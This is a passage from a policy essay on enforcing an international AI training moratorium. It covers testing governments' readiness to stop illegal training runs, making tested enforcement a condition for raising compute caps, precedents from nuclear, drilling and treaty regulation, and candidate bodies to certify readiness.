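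A legislature can also delegate the initial order to a career official. The minister could then stop the response only by countermanding the official, preferably in writing. This helps most when the minister would rather avoid the decision than openly protect the violator. An exercise can test part of this arrangement by having someone from the minister's office telephone halfway through and ask the official to wait. Evaluators can see whether the official records the call and continues, but not what the same official would do if a real minister threatened dismissal.

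Public commitments make inaction more embarrassing, but a government may still decide not to act. In August 2012 President Obama described the use of chemical weapons in Syria as a red line. A year later a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Obama asked Congress to authorise a strike, but the strike never took place. Syria agreed to give up its declared chemical weapons under a deal arranged by the United States and Russia. The commitment probably helped produce that deal, but it did not reliably predict military action.

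How a government handles minor breaches may be the best available evidence of its willingness to enforce a moratorium. There will be plenty of them, such as late chip declarations and delayed access for inspectors. Fining a politically connected company for a late declaration has real consequences for the government, so doing it shows some willingness to act, while always excusing such companies shows a reluctance that an exercise would not reveal. But even a good record on minor breaches doesn't establish what a government would do about a major one, when both acting and failing to act could have far more serious consequences.

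### The hazards of exercising

One risk of realistic exercises is that they reveal weaknesses to a potential violator. But under complete secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has fixed those weaknesses. Organisers could tell those who must fix a weakness, then publish it once a repeat test shows that the fix works. If the weakness is not fixed by the deadline, an independent body with security clearance should be told, so that secrecy does not protect the officials responsible.

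Frequent tests can also dull people's reactions, much as false alarms do. A senior security official thought the guards at Y-12 may have become complacent because of false alarms and the overuse of stopgap measures for broken equipment.

A rival may mistake an exercise for preparation to attack. In November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed procedures for nuclear war in the exercise Able Archer. According to Eurasia Review, Soviet forces took unusual readiness measures, and a later US intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared a real attack. Accounts differ on how close this came to disaster. A 1984 US intelligence estimate had concluded that Soviet leaders did not believe war was imminent. Among historians, Nate Jones takes the danger seriously in *Able Archer 83* (2016), while Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the familiar story greatly exaggerates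 it.

Organisers can take precautions without settling the dispute. MIRI's draft treaty permits cyber sabotage and even military force as a last resort, so a rival could reasonably worry about a drill in which a cyber unit practises disabling data centres. Advance notice would help but would spoil a no-notice test. The 1986 Stockholm agreement required European states to announce large military exercises 42 days ahead, but if the troops themselves received no warning, states had to notify each other only when the exercise began. A government testing its response to a compute-cap violation could similarly tell its rivals when the alarm goes out, through a channel that the people being tested cannot see.

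The country holding the exercise can also mistake it for a real event, as in the 1979 false alarm at the North American air-defence command. None of the aircraft that took off that day carried nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert level. Today, an invented event could lose its exercise label as it spreads through several AI-written summaries, and reach an official as what look like three separate reports. One invented event would then set off a trigger that requires two independent indicators. Eurasia Review suggests testing for this by removing a label or replaying an old briefing and measuring how far the false report spreads. Officials who receive an alarm would also need to trace each indicator back to a meter, a chip record or a person before counting it as independent.

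## Whether a tested response should be a condition for resuming training

Governments could require good exercise results before they raise or lift a compute cap, even if exercises predict real performance only roughly. They could also treat exercises as good practice and let training resume regardless of the results. A formal condition could delay resumption, and both supporters and opponents of resumption would try to influence whether officials judge that it has been met.

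### What existing proposals require

Miotti's draft treaty covers both testing and resumption but doesn't connect them. Article IV requires each state to test its emergency plans "at regular intervals". The plans must demonstrate that the state can stop a training run before or just after it crosses the cap, or stop a dangerous model from spreading, for example by cutting off the interface customers use to access it. Article VI, on ending the halt, requires only evidence that the new agency can build advanced AI safely. A state could therefore fail every test without delaying resumption. The draft also doesn't specify how often states should run the tests, who should judge them, or what happens if a state fails.

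The preamble sets the broader aim that human-level AI should wait until the world is confident of controlling it and has established "the necessary national and international governance measures". A working response to violations would presumably be one of those measures, so adding a test result to Article VI would fit the treaty's purpose. The yearly review conference under Article X could examine the results.

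Existing treaties offer little precedent. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the exit terms of eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found none with criteria for ending the treaty because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set expiry dates or let members leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for instance, allowed withdrawal after "extraordinary events", and the United States left it in 2002. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships, ran for about 14 years, after which any member could end it with two years' notice.

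Finke grades seven ways of deciding when to relax a compute cap, using criteria including accuracy and verifiability. A condition is accurate if it reflects the true level of risk, even when companies or opponents try to manipulate it. It is verifiable if everyone can tell whether it has been met.

| Option graded by Finke | Accuracy | Respect for sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
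| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| One AI project shared by all members | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Expiry on a fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

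Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, but recommends a compromise. The halt would last five years, while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree by then, they could extend the halt by two years or end it.

Finke's list does not include tested enforcement. The closest option is progress in preparedness, by which he means safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. He suggests that each state might have to submit a report on its plans, but a report can describe a response that nobody is able to carry out. The omission may partly follow from his assumptions that members have no technical means of halting each other's AI development and comply mainly to protect their reputations. Even under those assumptions, each member could show that it can stop a training run on its own territory.

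By Finke's criteria, tested enforcement would score badly on accuracy if it were the only condition for resuming training, because enforcement readiness is separate from the safety of the AI. It therefore makes sense only alongside a condition about the AI's safety. It would do better on verifiability, since outsiders can time a shutdown, though they can't measure a minister's resolve. Countries would also give up some sovereignty, because foreign evaluators would have to watch the exercises.

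### The argument and its premises

The case for requiring a tested response rests on five claims:

1. Resumed training gives violators more cover and more to gain.
2. Detecting violations does not deter them unless a response follows.
3. Responses that nobody has tested often fail.
4. Exercises reveal many of these failures at a bearable cost.
5. The pressure to repair them is greatest before the halt ends.

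Raising the cap makes violations harder to detect because large training runs become normal again. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an unapproved run on 100,000 H100s is in breach after four minutes. If governments raised the cap to 10^25 FLOP, a licensed run on the same chips would be lawful for 2.9 days, and its power readings would not change when it passed the cap. A violator could also gain more than during the halt, because companies would have rebuilt the teams and software that large runs need and renewed their chip orders.

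However, most companies have less reason to cheat if they can legally train larger models. A developer allowed to train up to 10^25 FLOP would risk its licence for a smaller improvement than one barred from training large models. There would probably be fewer violators, but the remaining ones would want systems more powerful than the new cap allows and would start from a stronger position. The claim is therefore more convincing about the seriousness of violations than about their number.

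Iklé's argument supports the claim about deterrence, but governments may also comply because they value their reputations, as Finke assumes, or because they fear the technology. A bad reputation does a violator little harm unless other states act on it, for example by refusing to trade. Fear of the technology would also be weaker after resumption, because governments would just have announced that somewhat larger systems were safe enough to build. An agreement that survived the halt without much enforcement might need more once training resumes.

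The claim that untested responses often fail relies on cases that people investigated because they went badly, and successes attract fewer inquiries. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission found "almost total confusion" in the emergency response outside the plant. In June 2026, the US government got Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours, with no known rehearsal, but Anthropic obeyed, which a developer training illegally might not do. Nobody knows how often an untested response to an illegal training run would fail, so a government would be unwise to assume that the rate is low.

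Exercises themselves are cheap at the scale of frontier AI. Borrowing 1,000 chips for a half-day shutdown costs about $36,000 in computing. The serious objection concerns delay, because every month without larger models forgoes whatever good they would have done. Let *D* be the delay in months, *q* the reduction in the chance of an unanswered violation that the exercises and repairs bring about, and *H* the harm from such a violation, measured in months of the benefits of resumption. The delay is worthwhile if

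*q* × *H* > *D*.

If three months of exercises and repairs cut the chance of an unanswered violation by five percentage points, the delay is worthwhile if such a violation would do more harm than five years of resumed training would do good. Someone who thinks a violation could end in human extinction will easily accept that it would, while someone who expects an illegal model to be only slightly better than the legal ones will not. Exercises cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how dangerous the technology is.

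Requiring a tested response may also add almost no delay. Scher and colleagues want a years-long record of successful safety research before the halt ends. Governments could hold their exercises during those years, so the requirement would postpone resumption only if getting ready took longer than the research.

The last argument for requiring a test before training resumes is about incentives. During a halt, companies want permission to resume, which only governments can give, and governments want the tax revenue and other benefits of resumed training. Once large runs are under way, enforcing a standard means interrupting them, and everyone who profits from them has a reason to find that the standard has been met. Enforcement matters from the first day of a halt, and a first test at the end would come years too late, so testing should start early, as Article IV requires. A later test is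 still needed because enforcers would have a new task after resumption, which is to pick out an illegal run among lawful ones.

Requiring every member to pass an exercise before a halt begins would let unrestricted training continue in the meantime, whereas requiring it before the halt ends would keep the existing restrictions in place. A government can therefore reasonably join a moratorium before it is ready to enforce it well, but it has less excuse for leaving the moratorium still unready.

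### Moving standards and unready states

Even if all five claims hold, the condition could be unworkable. People who never want training to resume could keep demanding a harder exercise, since it is always possible to add more countries, give less warning or make the violator cleverer. Companies have an interest in resuming, and Finke expects them to put substantial effort into satisfying any condition, whether or not they serve its purpose.

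Members could reduce both problems by setting the pass marks when they sign the agreement and requiring the same large majority to tighten or loosen them. Changes would apply only to future exercises. Members would also have to decide which faults count. A wrong telephone number that officials correct within minutes shouldn't stop training from resuming, but an order that reaches none of the right operators should.

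One unready state could also hold up all the others. It might be poor or badly organised, or it might fail deliberately because it is behind in AI and wants the leaders to stay paused. Finke suggests that approval from a chosen group of members could be enough to start the next phase. It would also help to apply the condition state by state. States that passed could host training runs up to the higher cap and those that failed would stay at the lower one, so a state that failed on purpose would mostly hurt itself.

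This works best for states with few chips. If a country with several large data centres can't stop an illegal run, violators can move there, bringing better methods developed after training resumes elsewhere. Other members could accept this risk if they had shown that they could respond from outside, for instance by closing cloud accounts and stopping chip deliveries. Otherwise, the state's unreadiness is a good reason to delay resumption. The delay can't be indefinite, because members who see no prospect of resumption may leave, which Finke's proposed agreement allows with four months' notice.

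### The emergency exercise rule for reactors

American nuclear regulation has already made an exercise a condition for starting a dangerous activity. Until Three Mile Island, state and local governments could choose whether to write emergency plans for the area around a reactor. A 1980 rule prohibited the NRC from licensing a reactor without "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in an emergency. The company and the surrounding governments had to hold a full-scale exercise within the year before a new plant's first full-power licence, and correct any deficiencies it revealed. FEMA assessed the response outside the plant and advised the NRC, which made the decision. The NRC also required plants already operating to submit plans.

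The rule led to a lot of testing. GAO (1984) reported that by August 1984 authorities had developed and tested plans for all 54 sites with operating plants, although its auditors thought more could and should be done.

In 1982 the NRC tried to take the exercises out of its public licensing hearings. It would still require an exercise before a plant ran at full power, but its staff would judge the results later, along with the final tests of the plant's equipment. The NRC argued that this would let companies hold the exercise closer to the start of operation, when it would be more meaningful. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, and the D.C. Circuit ruled in its favor, two to one, in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1984).

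The court reasoned that the law gave the public a right to a hearing on every important fact behind a licence, and the NRC admitted that it relied on the exercises. The judges also rejected the comparison with equipment tests. Engineers can check a reactor for leaks against fixed criteria, but anyone judging an exercise has to weigh what many observers saw of police, firefighters, company staff and volunteers, and those observers may disagree. The same would be true of a compute-cap exercise, except for simple measurements such as when the chips stopped.

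The ruling allowed the NRC to limit the hearings. The agency could consider only fundamental flaws, dismiss complaints that lacked serious evidence, and hold a short extra hearing just before the plant started. The dissenting judge thought requiring even these limited hearings went too far, because hearings cause delays that become very expensive when a plant is almost ready to run.

### Shoreham

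The Shoreham plant on Long Island was a severe test of this rule. Suffolk County concluded that Long Island could not be evacuated and refused to take part in planning, and New York State would not impose a plan on the county. The plant's owner, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), therefore wrote its own plan, under which its employees and contractors would direct traffic and warn the public. A state court held that the company had no legal authority to do either.

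The county also made it a crime to take part, without its legislature's approval, in a test that simulated the roles of county officials. A federal court struck the law down on 10 February 1986, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk* (1986). The exercise took place three days later.

GAO's *Emergency Planning* (1986) describes how FEMA ran the exercise under a plan in which federal officials played the roles of the absent state and local officials. Evaluators recorded five deficiencies, including delays in sending out bus drivers and traffic guides. The question of legal authority affected about a third of the exercise's objectives. FEMA had decided beforehand not to judge whether overall preparedness was adequate, because the governments that would have to respond were absent. Its regional director wanted the exercise report to state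 that FEMA could not give reasonable assurance of public safety without those governments, and he resigned rather than delete that sentence.

The hearings on the results lasted from March to June 1987, with 34 witnesses and 8,694 pages of transcript. In the NRC's *Initial Decision (Emergency Plan Exercise)* (1988), a licensing board found fundamental flaws that barred a full-power licence until LILCO corrected them. Most of the flaws involved communication. Messages broke down within the company's emergency organisation, the public received conflicting information, and journalists received wrong information.

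LILCO had argued that a flaw was not fundamental if more training or new equipment could readily fix it. The board replied that the difficulty of a repair affects only how much work is needed, and that the public lacks protection until the repair is made. An isolated mistake would not have barred the licence, but a failure throughout the exercise did. A moratorium could likewise allow training to resume despite an isolated mistake in an exercise, but not after a pervasive failure.

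Another ruling had found that the exercise left out too much of the plan. An NRC appeal board upheld that conclusion in September 1988, noting that an exercise limited to a plan's strong points would reveal no flaws. By then the exercise was too old to support a licence, even though the NRC had extended its validity from one year to two. The board conceded that the dissenting judge's warning about delay had proved "truer than he could have imagined". LILCO had already been through another exercise in June.

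Shoreham got its licence anyway. In late 1987 the NRC had changed its rules to let a company's plan assume that state and local governments would cooperate in a real emergency. The commissioners voted 4–0 in April 1989 to approve full-power operation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. But LILCO had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar, and its shareholders approved the agreement that June. The reactor never entered commercial operation. It had run only intermittently at low power, producing the equivalent of about two days at full power, according to the NRC. Lochbaum (2012), in *Fission Stories #74*, puts the cost of building it at more than $5 billion and of dismantling it at nearly $1 billion.

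The exercise requirement therefore exposed real faults and contributed to the delay, but local opposition and the sale agreement kept Shoreham closed. The case supports both fears about moving standards. Opponents refused to take part and then argued that a test without them was inadequate. The regulator eventually assumed the cooperation that the exercise could not demonstrate. A compute-cap exercise would be compromised in the same way if the organisers assumed that a reluctant ally would impose sanctions.

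LILCO could train its drivers better, but no exercise could also give it the legal authority it lacked to direct traffic.

Two other plants show how much harder it is to act against a reactor that already has permission to run. *County of Rockland v. US Nuclear Regulatory Commission* records that in 1982 the NRC found several remaining deficiencies in emergency preparedness around Indian Point, also in New York, but decided against closing the plant or restricting its operation. In a case about the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, a court told the NRC to reconsider a complaint about an exercise but left the plant's licence in force to avoid disruption. The plants differed in other ways, and the regulators may have had good reasons each time, but the pattern fits the claim that pressure to fix deficiencies is greatest before permission is granted.

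### Deepwater drilling after 2010

A US moratorium on deepwater drilling is a closer parallel in one respect, because the government stopped an existing industry and had to decide when to let it restart. It imposed the moratorium after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig on 20 April 2010 killed 11 people and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The well flowed until July, when engineers closed it with a capping stack, a heavy set of valves lowered onto the wellhead.

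The US government lifted its suspension of deepwater drilling on 12 October 2010, on terms set out in the Interior Department's *Salazar* (2010). Before drilling, each company had to show that it had enforceable arrangements for getting containment equipment promptly after a blowout, and its chief executive had to certify that the company had followed all the safety rules. According to NRDC's *Feds Lift Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), environmentalists objected that the suspension should last until investigators knew what had caused the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

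The first deepwater drilling permit came on 28 February 2011, four and a half months after the moratorium was lifted, according to BOEMRE (2011), the Interior Department's offshore regulator at the time. In the Oil & Gas Journal's *BOEMRE approves first deepwater drilling permit since accident*, its director gave "one simple reason" for granting it: the operator, Noble Energy, had shown that it could drill safely and contain a blowout. The evidence that it could contain a blowout was an official review and a contract to use a capping stack, according to Petroleum News. *First Deep Water Drilling Permit Issued* (Banerjee, 2011) reported that the department was also under growing pressure from courts and Congress to issue permits faster.

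Permits followed quickly after the first successful demonstration of containment. By the time BP, the company responsible for the well, received one, the regulator's successor, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), had counted 165 permits for 46 deepwater wells since the demonstration. Inspectors had tested capping stacks on the surface, but nobody had yet rehearsed the complete operation at sea.

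That rehearsal began on 24 July 2012, almost 17 months after the first permit. The Marine Well Containment Company, which the industry had set up after the spill, moved a 100-ton capping stack from near Houston to a site almost 200 miles offshore. It lowered the stack through nearly 7,000 feet of water onto a simulated wellhead and pressurised it to 10,000 pounds per square inch. BSEE called the drill unannounced, but only the start was a surprise. The Interior Secretary had publicly ordered a drill for that summer, and specialists had been preparing since May, according to the BSEE (2012) launch notice.

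The equipment passed the drill, but the crew had trouble securing the supports under the unit that supplied hydraulic fluid to close the valves before finding a workaround. On a real well, leaking oil would have made the same repair harder. The drill shows that even a successful response can contain a fault that reading a contract would not reveal.

The condition did get equipment built. GAO's *Oil and Gas* found that the industry had improved its ability to respond and had formed two organisations to supply containment equipment quickly. But the government's checks were less thorough than its announcements suggested, because the department had not fully documented its review process, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report eyes offshore well containment regulatory progress* (2012). Companies had to prove they had access to the means of response, but a full test came only after they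 had resumed drilling.

Relying on documents at first was easier to defend for drilling than it would be for AI training. A similar device had just stopped a real blowout, so the regulator had some evidence that the method worked. No government has stopped an illegal training run. Oil companies also controlled most of the response they had to demonstrate, whereas a company waiting to train a model can't pass a shutdown law or adopt a sanctions plan for its government.

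### One gate, several stages or a continuing duty

Governments could remove the cap entirely once they pass a single set of exercises. This is simple and gives companies a clear target, but it bases the whole decision on a few exercises, which can't rule out a high failure rate. Once the cap is gone, governments have no further reward to withhold. The temptation to choose an easy test would also be strongest under this design.

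They could also raise the cap in stages, with a test before each increase. Finke already envisages a series of gradual increases. Suppose the cap goes from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP and later to 10^26. At each stage, organisers could test whether officials can stop a lawful run that continues past its limit. The amount of illegal computing depends on how fast they respond:

excess = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × response time in seconds.

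If a training run on 100,000 H100s at 40% of capacity reaches a cap of 10^25 FLOP and continues, a response that takes ten hours lets it exceed the cap by 14%. A three-day response lets it reach slightly more than twice the cap. If officials needed 30 days, as in the Iran snapback procedure, the run would reach more than eleven times the cap. Members could agree to tolerate an excess of 20%, which would require a response within about 14 hours. If both the cap and the largest permitted cluster later grew tenfold, the deadline would stay the same.

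Each stage would also add to the record of how governments handle minor breaches by real companies, and other members could consult that record before the next increase. Governments would still have a reason to fix faults, because the next increase would depend on those repairs.

However, every stage creates another opportunity to obstruct. Shoreham's 1986 exercise was still in dispute 31 months later. If each of three stages led to a dispute of that length, one after another, they would take almost eight years. Members would therefore need a deadline for challenges, perhaps 60 days, with hearings limited to fundamental flaws. They would also have to decide what happens if the deadline passes without a ruling. Leaving the cap where it is would be safer but would reward obstruction, so the agreement should at least require a new decision by a fixed date.

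Under a continuing duty, governments would have to keep passing exercises after training resumed, and the cap would fall again if they stopped passing. This would address staff turnover, outdated contact lists and larger clusters, which a single test before resumption would miss. The reactor rules also require regular exercises after licensing, but Indian Point suggests that officials will hesitate to close something valuable because of a deficiency. If re-suspension were automatic, someone would have to justify continuing training rather than halting it.

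Suspending training worldwide whenever one country fails a drill would have its own problems. Stopping lawful training would be so costly that evaluators would feel great pressure not to record a failure. A state might also hide its weaknesses or ask for easier scenarios. And a government that had just shown it couldn't stop a training run would have to enforce the new suspension.

A milder version would avoid the worst of these problems. A state that failed would have 90 days to fix what went wrong and repeat the exercise. If it failed again, its cap would fall by one stage, and other members would stop approving chip deliveries for runs above the lower limit. Runs already under way could pause with their weights sealed on site. Because the penalty would affect only one country and could be reversed, evaluators would find it easier to record a failure honestly.

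Staged increases combined with this milder duty seem the best of these designs, provided members hold the exercises early and limit the disputes. The evidence is thin, because reactor licensing and deepwater drilling each reflect one country's experience with accidents, and neither regulator faced a rival government that wanted the response to fail. The first increase should therefore be small enough for governments to reverse, and its exercise should include ordering a lawful run back below the old cap.

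## Who would certify readiness

If the cap can rise only after a state passes an exercise, somebody has to certify that it passed. Certification is a formal statement by a named body that a state has met a stated standard of readiness. Choosing that body is difficult because nearly everyone competent to judge an enforcement exercise works for a government or company with an interest in the result.

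### Four roles and four tests

A decision to resume training involves four roles. Somebody sets the standard, such as a ten-hour limit for stopping the chips. Somebody runs the exercise, which includes choosing the scenario and keeping it secret from the players. Somebody judges whether the players met the standard, and somebody decides whether to lift the halt. One office could do all of this, but an official who has promised companies a decision by spring will be tempted to choose an easy scenario or grade it generously. At Y-12, the contractor whose guards were being tested also helped plan the tests.

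Most importantly, judging whether an exercise succeeded should be separate from deciding whether to allow larger training runs. Whether the chips stopped within ten hours is a question of fact. The decision to allow larger runs also depends on how safe the AI is and what rival states are doing, so political leaders should make it. They may reasonably keep the halt in force after a pass. If they want to lift it after a failure, they should have to say so publicly and give reasons, so that they cannot present their decision as a passing result.

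The certifier itself should meet four tests:

- It can see secret evidence, such as the real sanctions list and the intelligence behind an alarm.
- It is independent of anyone who gains from resumption, which excludes AI companies and also finance ministries that expect tax revenue from them.
- It has the technical skill to tell a training job that has stopped from one that has moved to another building.
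- Rival states accept its word.

The people cleared to read a government's secrets usually work for that government, so its rivals have good reason to doubt them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* acknowledges that it can be hard to find an auditor whom all parties trust, and suggests that hardware could do some of the checking instead. One option is a tamper-detecting power meter that reports how much energy the chips use. This could confirm when a cluster went idle, but not that the shutdown order was lawful or that officials had found the right customer. Experts disagree about whether hardware could satisfy rival states at all. The most optimistic estimate is that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it will never happen.

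### Reopening the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The US Department of Energy restarts its own nuclear facilities through a procedure called a readiness review, in which one group judges whether the facility is ready and a named official decides whether to restart it. The department used this procedure to restart the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico for radioactive waste from the nuclear weapons programme. In February 2014 a truck caught fire in the mine. Nine days later a waste drum burst after its contents reacted, and a small amount of radioactive material escaped past the filters into the open air. Waste disposal stopped for nearly three years.

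Two teams reviewed the site before it reopened. The contractor carried out the first review in October 2016 and found seven faults to correct before restarting and five that could wait, according to the Department of Energy's *WIPP Authorized to Resume Waste Emplacement* (2016). A team from the department then spent about two and a half weeks interviewing staff, checking records and watching operations and emergency drills. The department's *Operational Readiness Review for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2016) lists 21 faults to correct before the restart and 15 that could wait. For example, the emergency alert system needed improvement, and there were too few medical responders to cover all the work underground. Workers were also still parking vehicles on the wrong side of the tunnels, contrary to the escape plan, although the contractor had reported this in its review.

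The second team found three times as many urgent faults, but it also examined the department itself, so the difference doesn't prove that the first team was lenient. Seven of the second team's findings were against the department, including one that headquarters had not completed many of the corrective actions that followed the accident investigations. Evaluators of a compute-cap exercise should likewise be free to report faults in the treaty's inspectors and the exercise's organisers.

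The review team recommended a restart once the site had dealt with the 21 faults and 18 older problems, but the decision belonged to an official in the department's local field office. Separating the review from the decision was useful, but the separation was incomplete. The reviewers were independent of the repository but not of the department, since they came from its other sites and two of its support contractors. The field office that would authorise the restart was also one of the bodies they had criticised.

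In mid-December the department had accepted fixes for only six of the 21 faults, according to Weapons Complex Monitor. It authorised the restart on 23 December, so it accepted the other 15 in little more than a week. Some needed only paperwork, so this may have been reasonable. But a certifier should look more closely when a long list of repairs is suddenly complete just before a target date.

Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency that advises the department, also visited during the final week to observe the checks on the repairs. New Mexico's environmental regulator, NMED, had inspected the site under its own powers and gave a separate approval on 16 December (NMED 2016). The review team presented its findings at a public meeting on 15 December, and the department published the full report on the day it authorised the restart. NS Energy reported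 that waste disposal resumed in January 2017.

The rules for these reviews have changed since then. The repository's reviewers followed the Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Start Up or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2010), which, like the department's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024), applied to three categories of hazardous facility. The current order, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), covers only the two most hazardous. It lets a contractor's senior official approve a restart after a shutdown of more than two years, based on the contractor's own review, unless the department ordered the shutdown for safety reasons. The leader of a department review may not assess work they are directly responsible for, but the other members need only avoid this "to the maximum extent possible."

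A government that sets its own standard can weaken certification without changing any grades. A moratorium agreement should itself set the rules about who may judge, and members should need the same large majority to change those rules as to change the pass marks.

### Reactor licences, peer reviews and treaties

In American reactor licensing, FEMA advises on the emergency response outside the plant, and the NRC decides whether to grant the license. During a licensing hearing, the NRC presumes that FEMA's finding is correct unless somebody rebuts it. This gives the emergency specialists influence without letting them decide whether the country needs the reactor. But FEMA can decline to make a finding, as it did after the 1986 exercise at Shoreham. An AI agreement should specify that a country without a finding is not certified.

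The IAEA's peer-review missions give states advice without certifying them. A state invites experts from other countries to compare its emergency arrangements with IAEA safety standards. The experts recommend improvements, and the state decides what to do about them. Because nobody passes or fails, the state has less reason to hide its problems, but people may treat a friendly review as a certificate. In 2007 a mission to Japan described the nuclear regulator as effectively independent of the agency that promoted nuclear power, although the regulator was formally attached to it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a parliamentary inquiry found that the regulators had been far too close to the industry. A peer review would be a good way to prepare for a certification exercise but a poor substitute for one.

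The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has something close to a readiness condition. Article IV requires the verification system to be able to do its job when the treaty enters into force, but it does not name anyone who must certify that it can, and entry into force depends only on ratifications. If the nine missing states all ratified tomorrow, the treaty would take effect 180 days later whether or not the inspectors were ready. The clause still gives the CTBTO a strong reason to build monitoring stations and hold exercises like the one in Jordan. To make a similar clause a real condition for resuming AI training, governments would have to name a certifier and specify that the cap stays in place until it has reported.

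One person can also be given too much to certify. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 required the US president to certify several things to Congress every 90 days. Some were factual, such as whether Iran was fully implementing the nuclear deal. Another was a judgment about whether continuing to suspend sanctions was proportionate to what Iran had done and vital to American security. President Trump certified twice in 2017 but refused in October, arguing that sanctions relief was no longer proportionate. At the time, IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments.

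Trump's refusal to certify the Iran deal gave Congress 60 days to restore sanctions under a fast procedure. Congress did not restore them, and Trump left the deal the following May. Anyone who knew only that he had withheld the certificate could have concluded that inspectors had caught Iran cheating. A readiness certificate should therefore cover only what happened in the exercise.

### Candidates for an AI moratorium

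The table rates six possible certifiers against the four tests. The ratings are rough judgements, and two of the bodies exist only as proposals.

| Candidate | Access to secrets | Independence | Technical skill | Acceptance by rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each government certifies itself | High | Low | Varies | Low |
| The United States and China certify each other | Medium | Medium | High | High between the two |
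| Technical body in MIRI's draft | Medium | Medium | High if well staffed | High |
| Belfield's chip-import agency | Low | Medium | High if well staffed | Low in China |
| AI security institutes | High at home | Low | High on AI, low on sanctions | Low |
| Private auditors | Low | Depends on who pays | Medium | Low |

**National self-certification** is quick and cheap, and no foreigner has to see the sanctions list. The government also knows better than any outsider which of its plans are out of date. But it stands to gain from resumption, and other states cannot check its claims. The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues that AI developers' reports about themselves do not replace outside verification, and the same applies to governments. Self-certification would work better as a precondition for outside evaluation. A named minister would have to sign a statement that the government was ready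 and list every fault it knew about. If the evaluators then found a serious fault that officials had knowingly left out, the minister would have to explain why.

**Mutual certification by the United States and China** would make use of their suspicion of each other. Chinese evaluators have good reason to look for weaknesses in an American exercise, so a pass from them would be stronger evidence of readiness than a pass from an ally. Two evaluators can also catch more errors than one. In the earlier example where unready governments pass an exercise 20% of the time, a government that passed once had an 83% chance of being ready. Requiring it to satisfy two evaluators whose errors were independent would raise this to 96%, but would also raise the chance of wrongly failing a ready government from 5% to about 10%. If both evaluators watch the same easy exercise, they will make the same mistakes,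 and most of the benefit of having a second evaluator will be lost.

The two governments might also be less suspicious of each other than they appear. If both wanted to resume training, each could overlook the other's failures. Either government could instead withhold a certificate to win a concession on trade or Taiwan. Evaluators from other countries would make both kinds of bargain harder to hide, especially if they could publish a dissent.

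The technical body in MIRI's draft would already hold much of the evidence, because it would receive chip registers, monitoring data and inspection results. It would pass all of these to the United States and China. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors from both countries must also be present for any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and approve it in writing. By the time governments considered raising the cap, American and Chinese inspectors would have years of practice signing the same documents.

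The body's weakness is that the countries it would assess also control it. The Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, appoints the Director-General for four years and may renew the appointment once. It can also dismiss the Director-General at any time, so failing either country could put the Director-General's job at risk. Either country could also veto the body's decisions, including a finding that the country itself had failed. Surprise inspections would not solve this, because every Council member must agree to them, including any member under suspicion.

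Having certificates lapse unless the technical body renewed them would solve part of the problem, because a state that vetoed a failing grade would still have no certificate. Snapback works the same way, because a veto cannot preserve sanctions relief. Either power could still block the other's certificate out of spite. That would prolong the halt, which is the safer error, but members would need a deadline for resolving the dispute.

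**Belfield's agency** is the only candidate backed by a penalty. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency that would set standards for national AI regulation and monitor whether states met them. A separate agreement would bar states without a certified regulatory system from importing the most advanced chips, though a state that later complied could regain access. The threat is credible because a few allied countries control the supply and chips become outdated too quickly for states to rely on stockpiles.

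Belfield designed the agency for a world in which frontier training continues under supervision. Like the IAEA, it would both promote and regulate its technology, so it would have its own reason to favour resumption. He also thinks its members would probably be American allies and not China, and expects large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent the restrictions. An import ban would not affect chips already installed. A state could also have excellent regulations but be unable to stop a training run, so the agency would have to add exercises to its standards.

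A related proposal by Trager and colleagues, which Belfield discusses, would certify whole jurisdictions, as international bodies do in aviation and anti-money laundering. This is closer to what a moratorium needs, because governments, rather than companies or data centres, must be ready to enforce it.

**AI security institutes** are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Unlike the two international agencies, they already exist, and their staff understand training runs and know people at the companies. Ten countries and the EU formed a network of them, and Belfield expects that their shared testing methods could grow into international standards. But each institute belongs to a government that would be seeking a certificate, and China was not a founding member of the network. The institutes' experience is with models, so one that can measure whether a model helps with cyberattacks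 may know nothing about freezing a bank account. Their staff would be most useful as technical evaluators who check that a training run has stopped and account for the saved copies of the weights.

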